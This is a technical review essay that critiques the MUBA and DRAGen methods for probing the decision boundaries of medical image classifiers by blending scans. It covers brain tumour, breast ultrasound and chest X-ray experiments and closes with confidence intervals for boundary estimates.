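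Before drawing the histograms, Byfield's team used t-SNE to plot the values in the network's last layer before the classification and see where the blends fell. t-SNE arranges points on a page so that similar ones sit close together. The blends filled the gap between the healthy and the diseased scans, and the wrong answers lay mostly near the places where the label changed. Both results are expected, because a network's internal values usually change gradually as one scan fades into another, and under the larger-share rule most errors have to lie between the crossing point and the middle. The plot does confirm that blending reaches the region where the classifier changes its answer, which is enough for MUBA.

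The weaker model's boundary curve leaves out some pairs that involve the model's mistakes. If a model mislabels 11 of these 38 scans, it gives both ends the same label in between 147 and 231 of the 357 pairs, depending on how the mistakes divide between the classes. Those pairs have an even number of crossings, often none, so up to 65% of all pairs may be missing from the histogram. For the 97% model, only 17 or 21 pairs have the same label at both ends.

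### Which way the axis runs

The 97% model changed its answer mainly at mixing weights slightly below 0.5, which Byfield and colleagues read as a tendency to report tumours that aren't there. The 71% model changed its answer at about 0.3 on average, which they read as a bias towards "no tumour". These readings conflict because both averages are below 0.5, so on a shared axis both models lean the same way.

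Which way that is depends on what α measures. In the formula, α is the share of the class 0 image, but the text does not state which class is class 0. If it is the healthy class, a crossing at 0.3 means that the model answers "no tumour" as soon as the healthy scan makes up 30% of the blend, so it leans towards "no tumour". If class 0 is the tumour class, 30% of a tumour scan is enough for the answer "tumour", and the model leans the other way. Neither choice fits everything that the team writes about the two histograms:

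| Statement by Byfield and colleagues | If α is the healthy scan's share | If α is the tumour scan's share |
|---|---|---|
| 97% model: errors on the left are mostly healthy blends labeled "tumour" | conflicts | fits |
| 97% model: a boundary left of 0.5 is a lean towards "tumour" | conflicts | fits |
| 71% model: a boundary near 0.3 is a lean towards "no tumour" | fits | conflicts |
| 71% model: a boundary near 0.3 is closer to the "no tumour" class | conflicts | fits |

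The two statements about the 71% model contradict each other however the axis is defined. If the boundary were closer to the healthy scans, the model would answer "no tumour" for fewer of the interpolated images, so it would lean towards "tumour".

Counting rows suggests that the mixing weight is the tumour scan's share, but the team's breast cancer results suggest that it is the normal image's share, since they describe blends with weights between 0.8 and 1 as having a high proportion of "normal". If the brain histograms follow the same convention, the 97% model leans towards missing tumours, the reverse of what the team concluded. The conference version repeats all four statements. The histograms therefore show how far each boundary is from the middle, but not which way the models lean.

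The direction of the lean matters to patients because a lean towards "tumour" leads to false alarms and a lean towards "no tumour" leads to missed tumours. Sensitivity and specificity might have shown which way the 71% model leans. If most of its 11 mistakes were missed tumours, a lean towards "no tumour" would be more likely. The team reports only accuracy for this model. For the 97% model they also give an F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of "tumour" answers that are right, but its value of 0.98 fits a missed tumour and a false alarm equally well. A tester can avoid this ambiguity by labelling the two ends of the axis with the class names.

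### Three classes of breast image

MUBA compares two classes at a time, so a classifier with three classes gets three pairs of histograms. Byfield and colleagues tested it on a breast cancer model that distinguished benign, malignant and normal images with 80% accuracy. For the two pairs of classes that included "normal", the average crossing point was closer to 0.5. The boundary curves also had spikes between 0.8 and 1, where the blend is almost entirely a normal image.

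The team attributes the spikes to images "incorrectly labelled" normal, which need only a little of another class mixed in before the prediction changes. But these images come from the normal class, so the prediction "normal" is correct unless the dataset label is wrong. A simpler explanation is that a few normal images lie close to the boundary. Each is paired with every image of the other class, which is enough to make a spike. A blend of a normal and a benign image may also be classified as "malignant", and the paper's definition counts a change to this third class as a crossing. A tester should therefore record which two classes each crossing separates.

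Byfield's team also reports that errors shifted towards the normal class because of a high proportion of normal images, but normal was the smallest class, with 266 images against 891 benign and 421 malignant. These counts are also doubtful. The images appear to come from a public set of breast ultrasound scans for which Pawłowska, Karwat and Żołek (2023), in *Letter to the Editor*, count 133 normal, 437 benign and 210 malignant images. Byfield's count is exactly double for the normal class and almost exactly double for the other two. The public set includes masks, which are separate images marking the area of the lesion, so the team may have counted masks as scans. If masks were also used in training and testing, the 80% partly measures how well the network classifies masks, and some of the blends mix a scan with a mask.

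Pawłowska and colleagues found that 155 of the 780 scans were copies of others in the set, and that some lesions appeared as both benign and malignant. A random split can put one copy in the training set and another in the test set, which tends to inflate accuracy. The breast experiment shows that the procedure runs with three classes, but its histograms are weak evidence about how such a classifier handles patients' scans.

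### Should the answer change at 0.5?

Byfield and colleagues expect a good classifier's crossing points to center on 0.5. Small changes to an image, such as noise or a different scanner, can push it over the boundary, and they argue that this risk is lowest when the boundary is halfway between the classes. Geometry supports this for a single pair of scans, because the midpoint makes the smaller of the two margins as large as possible. If two scans are 10 units apart and the answer changes in the middle, each can move 5 units towards the other before its label changes. If the answer changes at a healthy share of 0.7, the diseased scan can move 7 units but the healthy scan only 3.

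This argument depends on the two classes being interchangeable, with equally large disturbances and equally serious mistakes. In screening, however, a missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm that a second examination can clear up, so developers often lower the threshold to raise sensitivity. Suppose a linear classifier gives a diseased scan a score of 2 and a healthy scan a score of −2. With a threshold of 0, the answer changes at a healthy share of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to −1 moves that point to 0.75. MUBA would then show a strong lean towards "diseased", as the developer intended.

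A tumour is also something present in a scan, while "healthy" means that nothing of the kind is there. Averaging a tumour with healthy tissue makes it fainter without removing it. Let c be the difference in brightness between the tumour and its surroundings, and σ the strength of the random noise in each scan. If the healthy scan is uniform at that spot and the noise in the two scans is unrelated, then in a blend with healthy share α

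contrast = (1 − α) × c

noise = σ × √(α² + (1 − α)²)

An even blend halves the tumour's contrast but also reduces the noise to about 71% of its original strength. If the contrast was originally 6 times the noise, it is still 4.2 times the noise in an even blend and 3.3 times at a healthy share of 0.6. The other patient's anatomy may hide the tumour, but often a radiologist would still see it. The larger-share rule counts the answer "tumour" at 0.6 as an error, so the error curve penalizes a classifier for detecting a faint tumour.

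A single classifier also cannot put every crossing point at 0.5 when patients differ in how ill they are. Suppose a linear classifier with a threshold of 0 gives a large tumour a score of 9, a small one 1 and a healthy scan −3. When each tumour scan is mixed with the healthy scan, the answer changes once the healthy scan makes up 0.75 of the mixture for the large tumour and 0.25 for the small one. A sensible classifier therefore produces a wide boundary curve, and the curve's average depends on how many large and small tumours are in the test set.

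Experiments with people give the premise some support, though only for everyday objects. In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) blended pairs of small photographs from ten categories, such as birds, cats and trucks, and asked 70 people to pick the blend that looked like an even mixture. On average, they picked blends close to 0.5. But for 101 of the 249 pairs, at least one version of the task gave an average choice 0.15 or more away from the middle. In a second experiment, 81 people estimated each category's share of a blend, and they judged one even blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird. If perception varies this much when both categories have visible features, 0.5 is a poor standard for a single pair of scans, and even the average over many pairs may not be at 0.5 when one category is defined by the absence of a feature.

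There is more reason to expect a boundary at 0.5 in networks trained with mixup. Mixup trains a network to output the share of each class in a blend, so its answer should change near the middle. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) predicts that if a point lies only on lines between one class and others, and is always closer to that class, a mixup classifier will assign it to that class. But Byfield's team reports only flips and rotations as augmentations, so there is no particular reason to expect a boundary at 0.5 in its models.

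In his later interview with Qualitest, Byfield left clinicians to judge the boundary and did not mention 0.5 as a standard. Their judgment is a better standard than 0.5 because it allows for faint tumours and the purpose of the test, but it depends on clinicians agreeing with one another. Byfield pointed out that radiologists may read the same scan differently. He also described a small experiment in which clinicians agreed less often with diagnoses they believed came from AI, although people had made all of them. Clinicians who judge a boundary should therefore not know how the classifier labeled each image. In July 2025, Byfield's team had completed only a non-clinical trial and was starting to move to clinical images.

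Testers should not rely on their own idea of a borderline case. NHS England's *The RISE Tool* (2024) describes a successor to MUBA that uses generated images. Its developers concluded that their guesses about edge cases did not match the boundary of an animal classifier.

### Comparing two versions of a model

MUBA is easier to justify for comparing two versions of the same classifier, because the tester does not need to know where the boundary should be. Byfield and colleagues warn that developers who pursue higher accuracy may reintroduce faults they had already fixed. If an update moves the boundary without changing accuracy on the test scans, the boundary curve can show the shift.

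The tester should use the same pairs and mixing weights for both versions and subtract the crossing points pair by pair. Each line then keeps its length, so the tester can convert a shift in mixing weight into a distance. On a line 30 units long, a move from 0.62 to 0.48 shifts the boundary by 4.2 units. If α is the healthy scan's share, the new version's output changes to "tumour" at a higher share of the tumour scan. Deciding whether that is an improvement requires clinicians' judgment and a test on real scans.

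Comparing only the averages of the two histograms can mislead, because when the classifier starts mislabeling a scan, that scan's pairs drop out of the histogram. Suppose 20 tumour scans cross at 0.5 with every healthy scan, and a twenty-first, with a very faint tumour, crosses at 0.08. The average crossing point is 0.48. An update then makes the classifier miss the faint tumour and changes nothing else. The low crossing points drop out and the average rises to 0.5. By MUBA's standard the classifier has improved, although it now misses a patient's tumour. A tester can catch this by listing the pairs that no longer have a crossing.

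Grouping the results by scan also helps. Each tumour scan in the brain experiment belongs to 17 pairs. If nearly all of a scan's crossing points are close to its own end of the line, mixing in a small amount of almost any healthy scan changes the answer. A clinician can then look at that scan and judge whether the tumour is hard to see.

The triplet planes that Somepalli's team had already drawn in 2022 can also be drawn from predicted labels alone, so Byfield's team goes too far in calling this kind of insight without confidence scores unique to MUBA. MUBA adds a simple summary that a software tester can produce for any classifier using two sets of labeled scans.

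### Balance between classes and fairness between patients

Byfield and colleagues present MUBA as a way to evaluate "prediction fairness", which in their experiments means balance between classes. They expect both histograms to be roughly symmetrical if a model predicts "tumour" and "no tumour" equally well. In medicine, fairness more often means that a classifier works as well for one group of patients as for another, such as women and men. The experiments did not divide patients into such groups. NHS England's *AI Assurance Research Path*, an overview of the team's projects, lists boundary analysis separately from work on demographic bias in training data.

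A classifier can be balanced between classes and still treat groups of patients differently. Suppose that crossing points center on a healthy share of 0.4 for women and 0.6 for men, with equal numbers of pairs from each group. The classifier then needs 60% of a woman's tumour scan before it answers "tumour", but only 40% of a man's. Combining the groups would hide this difference, because the histogram would still have the symmetry around 0.5 that Byfield's team looks for.

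Separate histograms would reveal a difference between groups, such as women and men, provided that the tester pairs scans only within a group. Pairing a woman's tumour scan with a man's healthy scan would mix the effect of disease with the effect of sex. Even then, a difference between the histograms could have a medical cause. If the women in the test set had smaller tumours, their crossing points would be lower even if the classifier treated both sexes alike. To rule this out, the tester would need to compare patients with tumours of similar size, but a set of 38 scans is too small for that.

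## DRAGen: what surrounds a group of patients in the classifier's decision space

MUBA describes how a classifier treats the scans in a test set. DRAGen uses blends of those scans to predict which mistakes the classifier will make on types of patients missing from the test set. Burgon, Petrick and colleagues presented this idea at the FDA's 2023 Science Forum in *Predicting AI model behavior on unrepresented subgroups*.

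### Three patients of the same kind

DRAGen blends three scans from the same class, whereas MUBA blends a diseased scan with a healthy one. Burgon and colleagues chose scans from one class because a blend has no true label. If all three patients are infected, "infected" is the natural answer for every blend, and the tester can count how often the classifier gives it.

The tester draws three patients at random from one subgroup, such as COVID-negative Black women in their 40s, samples points evenly on the plane through their X-rays and runs the resulting blends through the classifier. The share of blends that gets each label is the triplet's decision region composition. The tester then averages over many triplets:

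composition for class k = average share of blends labeled k, over all triplets from class k

Suppose a classifier labels 90% of the blends of COVID-negative patients' X-rays "negative", but only 60% of the blends of COVID-positive patients' X-rays "positive". If it is about equally accurate on real X-rays of both classes, "negative" is its preferred class.

Matching the patients on sex, race, age group and COVID status allows the same triplets to test a classifier of any of these characteristics. It also makes improbable combinations of characteristics less likely.

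A blend of patients from one group is less certain to keep their disease status than their sex or age. Three COVID patients may have shadows in different parts of their lungs. In an even blend of their scans, each shadow keeps only a third of its contrast and fades more than the noise does, like a tumour in a blend of two scans. Healthy lungs have no such shadows, so even a good classifier might label some blends of infected patients "negative". Burgon's team assumes that a blend keeps the characteristics of its subgroup and recommends further study of this assumption.

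### How a preferred class can arise

With a linear classifier, composition can be lopsided even when accuracy is not. If the classifier labels all three scans correctly, it also labels every blend inside their triangle correctly, because the blend's score is an average of three scores on the same side of the threshold. Wrong answers inside the triangle therefore require at least one mislabeled scan. At 64% accuracy, about that of Burgon's COVID classifier, only 26% of triplets (0.64³) would have no mislabeled scans if the mistakes were independent.

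How much of the triangle a mislabeled scan affects depends on the scores. With a threshold of zero, two scans with scores s₁ and s₂ above it and a third with score −s₃ below it, the share of the triangle below the threshold is

s₃/(s₃ + s₁) × s₃/(s₃ + s₂)

Suppose a classifier gives a score of 1 to every scan it labels "positive" and −3 to every scan it labels "negative", and correctly labels 64% of the patients in each class. For a triplet with two scores of 1 and one of −3, the "negative" region covers 3/4 × 3/4, or 56%, of the triangle. Across all possible triplets, the classifier labels 82% of the blends from negative patients "negative", but only 47% of the blends from positive patients "positive".

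With these scores, the mistakes would also be lopsided if the patients changed. If each score moved up or down by 2 with equal probability, half of the 1s would fall below zero, but none of the −3s would rise above it. The classifier would then correctly classify 82% of the negative patients and 32% of the positive ones. Composition can predict the type of error in this example because the "positive" answers are close to the boundary and the "negative" answers are far from it.

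A tester could see the same thing in a histogram of the scores for real scans, without blending any of them. As with crossing points, blends can add information only where the boundary is curved. Burgon and colleagues do not compare DRAGen with a score histogram, so it is unclear how much the blends contributed to their results.

### The chest X-ray experiment

Burgon's team used chest X-rays from the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), one per patient. When a patient had several, they chose the one taken closest to the patient's COVID test. Their classifiers had one clinical task, telling COVID-positive from COVID-negative patients, and three demographic tasks: telling women from men, Black from white patients, and patients in their 40s from patients in their 60s.

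To imitate a limited dataset, the team developed the classifiers on 16 subgroups, one for each combination of these characteristics. The subgroups contained 3,728 of the 11,514 eligible patients. The other 7,786, whom the team calls unrepresented, were of another race, in another age group, or both.

The team trained on half of the represented patients and used 10% to choose the model and its thresholds. Another 20% formed an evaluation set, which supplied the triplets and the main accuracy figures, and the last 20% formed an independent test set. The team made 25 such splits by choosing the evaluation patients in five ways and, for each choice, dividing the development patients in five ways.

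Each classifier averaged the scores of an ensemble of 20 ResNet-18 networks. The networks had first learned to match altered copies of the same unlabeled X-ray. The thresholds gave about equal error rates for the two classes on the patients used for model selection.

The team used fifty triplets from each subgroup, which made 800 per ensemble, or 400 for each class in each task. They also tried more triplets with one ensemble, and the composition hardly changed beyond fifty per subgroup. This does not establish how many different patients the triplets should come from.

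### Preferred classes and ordinary accuracy

Every task had a preferred class, which was female for sex, white for race, negative for COVID status and 60s for age. These preferences were consistent across the data splits, and those for sex, race and COVID status reappeared in a further experiment, in which the team ignored age and so had more patients for training. All the experiments used the same repository, network design and training method, and Burgon and colleagues suspect that at least one of these strongly affects which class is preferred.

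The table compares the preferred classes with accuracy on real X-rays of represented patients.

| Task | Preferred class and alternative | Correct in evaluation set | Correct in independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | female / male | 89.9% / 86.6% | 92.3% / 87.1% |
| Race | white / Black | 79.2% / 80.0% | 81.5% / 78.9% |
| COVID status | negative / positive | 64.1% / 63.8% | 63.3% / 62.4% |
| Age group | 60s / 40s | 79.9% / 73.6% | 77.1% / 72.1% |

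Burgon's team concludes that nobody could have inferred the preferred classes from these accuracies. Yet the preferred class was the more accurate one on all four tasks in the independent test and on three in the evaluation set. The gaps for race and COVID status are too small to mean much, since the individual figures have spreads of about 3 to 6 percentage points. Still, picking the more accurate class in the independent test would have identified all four preferred classes, so a fair trial of DRAGen should compare it with this rule.

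### Seven predictions about unrepresented patients

The team checked the preferences against the unrepresented patients in two situations. Under population shift, one of the classifier's two options is still correct, but the patient is unfamiliar in some other way, as when the sex classifier is given an 80-year-old woman. In cross-reactivity, neither option is correct, as when the age classifier has to place the same woman in her 40s or 60s.

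| Task and patients | Preferred class | Result | Did the preference appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, unrepresented patients | female | women 91.5% ± 4.7% correct, men 80.4% ± 5.5% | yes |
| COVID status, unrepresented patients | negative | negative 75.7% ± 9.1% correct, positive 57.2% ± 6.1% | yes |
| Race, unfamiliar ages | white | white 76.8% ± 3.7% correct, Black 78.6% ± 4.0% | no |
| Age group, unfamiliar races | 60s | 60s 78.6% ± 4.3% correct, 40s 75.6% ± 7.1% | not clearly |
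| Race, neither Black nor white | white | 71.0% ± 5.0% classed as white | yes |
| Age group, under 40 or at least 70 | 60s | 12.9% ± 3.2% of those under 40 classed as 60s, 5.5% ± 3.5% of those 70 or older as 40s | slightly |
| Age group, 50s | 60s | 56.2% ± 5.9% classed as 60s | slightly |

Three of the seven predictions clearly succeeded, and two succeeded by small margins. The other two failed, since the race result was slightly in the wrong direction and the age difference was well within the spread. The three clear successes were on different tasks, and guessing would get all three right one time in eight. The two small successes add little because both concern the preference for "60s", which was already visible in ordinary accuracy. In the evaluation set, the classifier misclassified 26% of patients in their 40s as being in their 60s, but only 20% of patients in their 60s as being in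 their 40s.

The figures after ± appear to be standard deviations over the 25 splits. They do not include the uncertainty from having a limited number of unrepresented patients, because every split used the same ones. That uncertainty matters for the age result under unfamiliar races, where the repository has only 55 patients in their 40s and 67 in their 60s, so a real preference of several points could go unnoticed. A small sample cannot explain the race result under unfamiliar ages, which covers 7,480 patients. The 71.0% figure covers 306 patients, 265 of them Asian, so it is weak evidence about the American Indian, Alaska Native and Pacific Islander patients.

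For COVID, the classifier missed about 36 of every 100 infected people in the evaluation set and 43 of every 100 in the unrepresented groups. Its false alarms fell from about 36 to 24 per 100 uninfected people. These changes would matter to patients, but a manufacturer that reported only overall accuracy could miss them, because the average of the classifier's accuracy on infected and uninfected people rose from 64.0% to 66.5%.

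### A shift in scores at the same threshold

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. It measures how well the classifier ranks patients and does not depend on the threshold. Burgon and colleagues report that AUROC did not fall substantially on the unrepresented patients. The COVID classifier therefore still ranked these patients about as well, but its scores seem to have moved towards "negative" relative to the threshold.

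*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern without using blends. The study tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals and compared race groups within each hospital. None of the models had a statistically significant race difference in AUROC, but 107 had a significant difference in false positives at one hospital and 54 did at the other. The median gaps were 12 and 6 extra false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding, respectively.

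This independently supports the idea that differences between patients often change the type of error more than the ranking, although it does not test whether blends can predict the direction of that change. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold for each patient group before retraining the model. A hospital could use DRAGen's prediction to decide which error to look for first, but it would need labeled scans from its own patients to measure the shift.

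### Does the number of unfamiliar characteristics matter?

To explain the mixed results under population shift, Burgon's team suggests that the classifier may handle one unfamiliar patient characteristic but start to perform worse with more than one. Patients could be unfamiliar in both age and race in the sex and COVID tasks, but in only one respect in the race and age tasks.

The patient numbers make this unlikely. Only 184 of the 7,786 unrepresented patients were unfamiliar in both age and race, including 101 (2.4%) of the 4,128 with COVID. Even missing all 101 could not explain a fall of 6.6 points in the share of positive patients the classifier got right. Nearly all of the change must come from patients who were unfamiliar in only one respect, usually age.

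Age could affect the COVID result in a simpler way. Among the unrepresented patients, those aged 70 or over made up 48% of the negative patients but 32% of the positive ones, while those under 40 made up 25% of the negative patients and 35% of the positive ones. If the classifier tended to predict "negative" for one of these age groups, the result would depend partly on the mix of ages. Reporting errors separately for each age group would show whether this tendency occurs in all of them or only one.

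### Is the preferred class a default answer?

DRAGen assumes that a blend resembles a patient who is missing from the test set. But averaging three X-rays weakens the details in which they differ and lays three sets of ribs over one another. The classifier may favor one class for blends just because it defaults to that class when an image contains little it can use. Burgon and colleagues do not test this alternative explanation.

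Networks do have such default answers. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) gave networks increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as photographs with more and more noise. Across eight datasets, the outputs tended towards a constant close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is each class's share of the training labels. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals in the later layers, so that the network's fixed constants dominate the output. They also found exceptions, including adversarial examples.

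Class shares alone do not explain the preferences in the X-ray experiment. Among the represented patients, 61% were in their 60s and 53% were white, which matches the preferred classes, and there were almost as many women as men. But 58% had COVID, so a default to the more common class would be "positive", and the team found a preference for "negative". If the team trained on equal numbers from each subgroup, the shares would favor neither class.

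Even with equal shares, the threshold could decide the outcome. Suppose uninformative images get a score of 0.50 and the error rates on real X-rays are equal at a threshold of 0.52. Every uninformative image is then labeled "negative". Equalizing the error rates guarantees balance only on images like those used to set the threshold, and blends may have a different distribution of scores.

Changes in brightness could also affect the predicted race. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, removed all structure from X-rays and kept only the percentage of pixels at each grey level. From these percentages, a program predicted whether a patient was recorded as Black or white with an AUROC of up to 77%, where 50% is chance. Blending changes the percentages, so it could change the predicted race even if the network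 ignored the overlapping ribs.

Other results suggest that contrast is only part of the explanation. According to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, blurring, noise and lower resolution make it harder for AI to recognize race but do not remove the signal. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) measured how much information about race was encoded in disease classifiers. Evening out the contrast of the X-rays left the amount about the same, while cropping to the lungs or masking everything else reduced it on data from another hospital. But these classifiers were trained on the altered images, whereas DRAGen shows blended images to a network that was not trained on any.

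DRAGen could still be useful if the network is giving a default answer. If unfamiliar patients also push the network towards its default, blends could predict the errors correctly, but for a different reason from the one the team gives. Such errors would be easy to overlook, because "COVID-negative" is an ordinary answer for a chest X-ray. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that a plausible default is in some respects more dangerous than a wildly wrong output, because it arouses less suspicion.

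### An experiment to separate the explanations

A tester could separate the effects of blending by comparing four kinds of image from the same subgroups:

| Test image | Reduced contrast | Overlapping anatomy | Several patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| One X-ray with its contrast lowered | yes | no | no |
| Three X-rays of one patient, slightly shifted and averaged | yes | yes | no |
| A normal triplet blend with its contrast restored | no | yes | yes |
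| A normal triplet blend | yes | yes | yes |

The tester would match the contrast and average brightness of the altered images to those of normal blends, then compare the classifier's predictions for them with its predictions for the original X-rays. If single X-rays with lower contrast produced the same preferred class, mixing patients would not be needed to explain the preference. If the preference appeared only when the anatomy overlapped, the faint, overlapping ribs would be the likely cause. DRAGen's explanation would gain support if the preference appeared in both kinds of triplet blend but in neither kind of image made from a single patient. MIDRC has several images for some patients, so the tester could build the second group from the same repository.

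The more important comparison is how well each kind of image predicts errors on real patients. The tester would need many classifiers, trained with different class shares, network designs and data, so that some preferred one class on triplets and another on degraded single X-rays. Testing them all on patients who were missing from development would show which preference matches the errors more often. If lowering the contrast of single X-rays worked as well as blending, it would be a simpler test. The comparison should also include the score histogram and the rule of picking the more accurate class.

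### The software and its limits

The FDA's *DRAGen* documentation lists three inputs: the images, a table that links each image to the patient's characteristics, and the trained model in ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks. The program classifies the blends and produces data files and charts of the composition, grouped by the class of the triplet. Users don't need to know how the manufacturer trained the model, and the method uses only predicted labels. But an ONNX file normally contains the whole network, so a hospital that can only send images to a finished product would have to write its own version of the test.

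According to the FDA's catalogue entry, the tool handles only two-class classifiers, the agency has tested it only on Linux, and nobody yet knows how many samples a reliable estimate requires. The tool's inclusion in the catalogue does not prove that it works for every device.

Burgon and colleagues warn against using composition to decide which of two models generalizes better. Suppose model A correctly labels 80% of the blends from negative patients and 60% of those from positive patients, while model B correctly labels 70% of both. B is more balanced near the available patients, but its orderly regions may not extend as far from them as A's do. To compare the models, a tester would have to know how far each model's orderly regions extend and how far away the new patients lie, and the team knows of no reliable way to measure either. MUBA's comparison of two versions avoids this limitation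 because it measures only how far the boundary has moved between the same pairs of scans.

The evidence also comes from a narrow range of cases. The 2023 presentation listed the non-clinical tasks as a limitation and announced an extension to clinical ones. *A tool for the assessment of AI generalizability via decision space composition* (Burgon, Petrick and colleagues, 2024) used a COVID classifier as a case study. It again found similar accuracy for both classes on the original test set but a gap between them on unrepresented patients. The main experiment also used COVID, and its classifier was right only about 64% of the time. The FDA's catalogue entry dates from September 2025 but cites no study later than 2024, and no team appears to have published an independent test of DRAGen in 2025 or 2026. Whether DRAGen can predict errors in an accurate classifier for another disease therefore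 remains untested.

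## How much a boundary estimate depends on the patients sampled

The 357 pairs and 21,420 blends in the brain tumour experiment by Byfield and colleagues all come from 38 scans, 17 healthy and 21 with a tumour. A different 38 scans would have produced different histograms, and a tester needs to know how different before concluding anything from an average crossing point of 0.45 instead of 0.5.

### 37 of 38 and 27 of 38

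Accuracy is the easier case because each scan counts once. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals include the true value for 95% of the test sets one might draw. For 37 correct answers out of 38, the lower limit of the exact interval is the accuracy p at which a classifier would get 37 or more right only 2.5% of the time:

38p³⁷(1 − p) + p³⁸ = 0.025

The solution is p = 0.862. The table gives the intervals for both of Byfield's brain tumour models, along with Wilson's interval, a common approximation.

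| Model | Correct | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "97% accurate" | 37 of 38 | 86.2% to 99.9% | 86.5% to 99.5% |
| "71% accurate" | 27 of 38 | 54.1% to 84.6% | 55.2% to 83.0% |

The gap between the two exact intervals is less than two percentage points. If the better model had made one more mistake, its lower limit would have fallen to about 82% and the intervals would have overlapped. Because both models classified the same scans, a tester can also compare them scan by scan. In that comparison, a difference of ten scans is too large to attribute to chance. One model therefore performs better on scans of this kind, but the difference could be anywhere from roughly 10 to 40 percentage points.

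The intervals for each type of error are wider still. If the better model's one mistake was a false alarm, its specificity was 16 out of 17, with an exact interval from 71% to 99.9%.

In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), André, Heitz and colleagues tested such intervals by simulating thousands of test sets from the results of 19 models on each of 12 medical classification tasks. Exact intervals for accuracy were consistently wider than necessary, and Wilson's did best on very small test sets. A classification study typically needed about 250 cases to get an interval 10 percentage points wide, whereas Byfield's team had 38 cases and reported no intervals.

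### Why 357 pairs are not 357 observations

Each pair shares its healthy scan with 20 other pairs and its tumour scan with 16 others. For example, one patient's unusually faint tumour contributes 17 crossing points.

Statisticians call an average over all pairs from two samples a two-sample U-statistic. AUROC is another example, since it is the share of diseased–healthy pairs in which the diseased scan gets the higher score. Brunner and Konietschke (2024), in *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance*, derive the exact variance for that case by sorting all combinations of two pairs into four groups: the same pair twice, pairs sharing a scan from the first class, pairs sharing a scan from the second class, and pairs with no scan in common. The last group contributes nothing, because unrelated pairs vary independently. The same sorting works for crossing points. With n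 healthy and m tumour scans,

variance of the average = [ζ₁₂ + (m − 1)ζ₁ + (n − 1)ζ₂] / (nm)

Here ζ₁₂ is the variance of a single crossing point, ζ₁ is the covariance of two crossing points that share a healthy scan, and ζ₂ is the covariance of two that share a tumour scan. When n and m are large, this is close to

ζ₁/n + ζ₂/m

which is also the limiting form that Duchi (2021), in *U Statistics*, gives for one observation from each sample. The number of pairs has dropped out, leaving only the numbers of original scans. The number of blends per pair was never in the formula, because extra blends only locate each crossing point more exactly.

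Byfield's team did not publish these variances, so the following values are made up. Suppose crossing points have a standard deviation of 0.2, so that ζ₁₂ = 0.04, and let ζ₁ = 0.01 and ζ₂ = 0.02. For 17 healthy and 21 tumour scans, the variance of the average is

(0.04 + 20 × 0.01 + 16 × 0.02) / 357 = 0.00157

The standard error is the square root of this, 0.040. If the average crossing point is 0.45, the intervals are as follows:

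| What the tester treats as independent | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 21,420 blends | 0.003 | 0.44 to 0.46 |
| 357 pairs | 0.011 | 0.43 to 0.47 |
| 17 healthy and 21 tumour scans | 0.040 | 0.37 to 0.53 |

The first row uses the share of blends that the classifier labels "tumour", which is nearly the same as the average crossing point if α is the healthy scan's proportion of the blend and each line has one crossing. A tester who relied on either of the first two rows would conclude that the boundary lies off-centre, but the third row doesn't support that conclusion. With variances like these, Byfield's finding that the better model's boundary was "slightly to the left" of 0.5 could be due to which patients happened to be in the test set.

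Using all 357 pairs still reduces the standard error by about a fifth compared with using only 17 pairs that have no scan in common, which would give 0.049. The 357 pairs give about the same precision as 25 independent ones. To reduce the error much further, the tester needs more scans of both classes. Doubling both groups would bring the standard error down to 0.028. With only 17 healthy scans, it could not fall below 0.024 however many tumour scans the tester added.

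Comparing two versions of a classifier on the same pairs needs fewer scans. A faint tumour has an unusual crossing point in both versions, so subtracting one crossing point from the other removes most of the tumour's effect. Suppose the difference between versions has ζ₁ = ζ₂ = 0.0004 and a total variance of 0.0017. The standard error of the average difference is then about 0.007, so a shift of 0.04 would be easy to detect, even though neither version's average is known to better than about ±0.08.

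### Resampling patients

The formula needs values for ζ₁ and ζ₂, as well as a crossing point for every pair. A bootstrap avoids the first requirement and copes with gaps in the second. It imitates the drawing of new test sets by sampling repeatedly from the existing one. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, analyses a version for data in rows and columns, which fits MUBA if each healthy scan has a row and each tumour scan a column:

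1. Run the classifier on all the blends once and enter the crossing points in a table with 17 rows and 21 columns. Leave a cell empty if the pair has no crossing.
2. Draw 17 rows at random with replacement, so that some scans appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Draw 21 columns in the same way, independently of the rows.
4. Fill a new table with the crossing points where the drawn rows and columns meet. A scan drawn twice brings all its crossing points twice.
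5. Calculate the average crossing point and the share of empty cells in the new table.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 at least 1,000 times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the averages is the confidence interval.

None of this requires further queries to the classifier. The same draws can also put a band around each bar of the histogram.

Drawing individual pairs instead of scans would understate how much the average varies. In the earlier example, 20 tumour scans cross at 0.5 and a faint one crosses at 0.08. When the tester draws columns, the faint tumour is missing from 36% of the new tables and appears twice or more in many others, so the average has a standard deviation of 0.020. When the tester draws from the 357 pairs instead, almost every draw includes about 17 of the faint tumour's pairs, and the standard deviation is only 0.005.

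Owen cites a proof that no bootstrap is exact for tables of this kind and shows that resampling rows and columns separately usually overstates the variance a little. In a small, complete table, this method can also understate the variance. With the variances from the example above, Owen's formula implies an average bootstrap variance equivalent to a standard error of 0.039, compared with a true value of 0.040. Resampling pairs gives a standard error of 0.010. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the approach to more than two factors, which would suit a test that also varies the training run.

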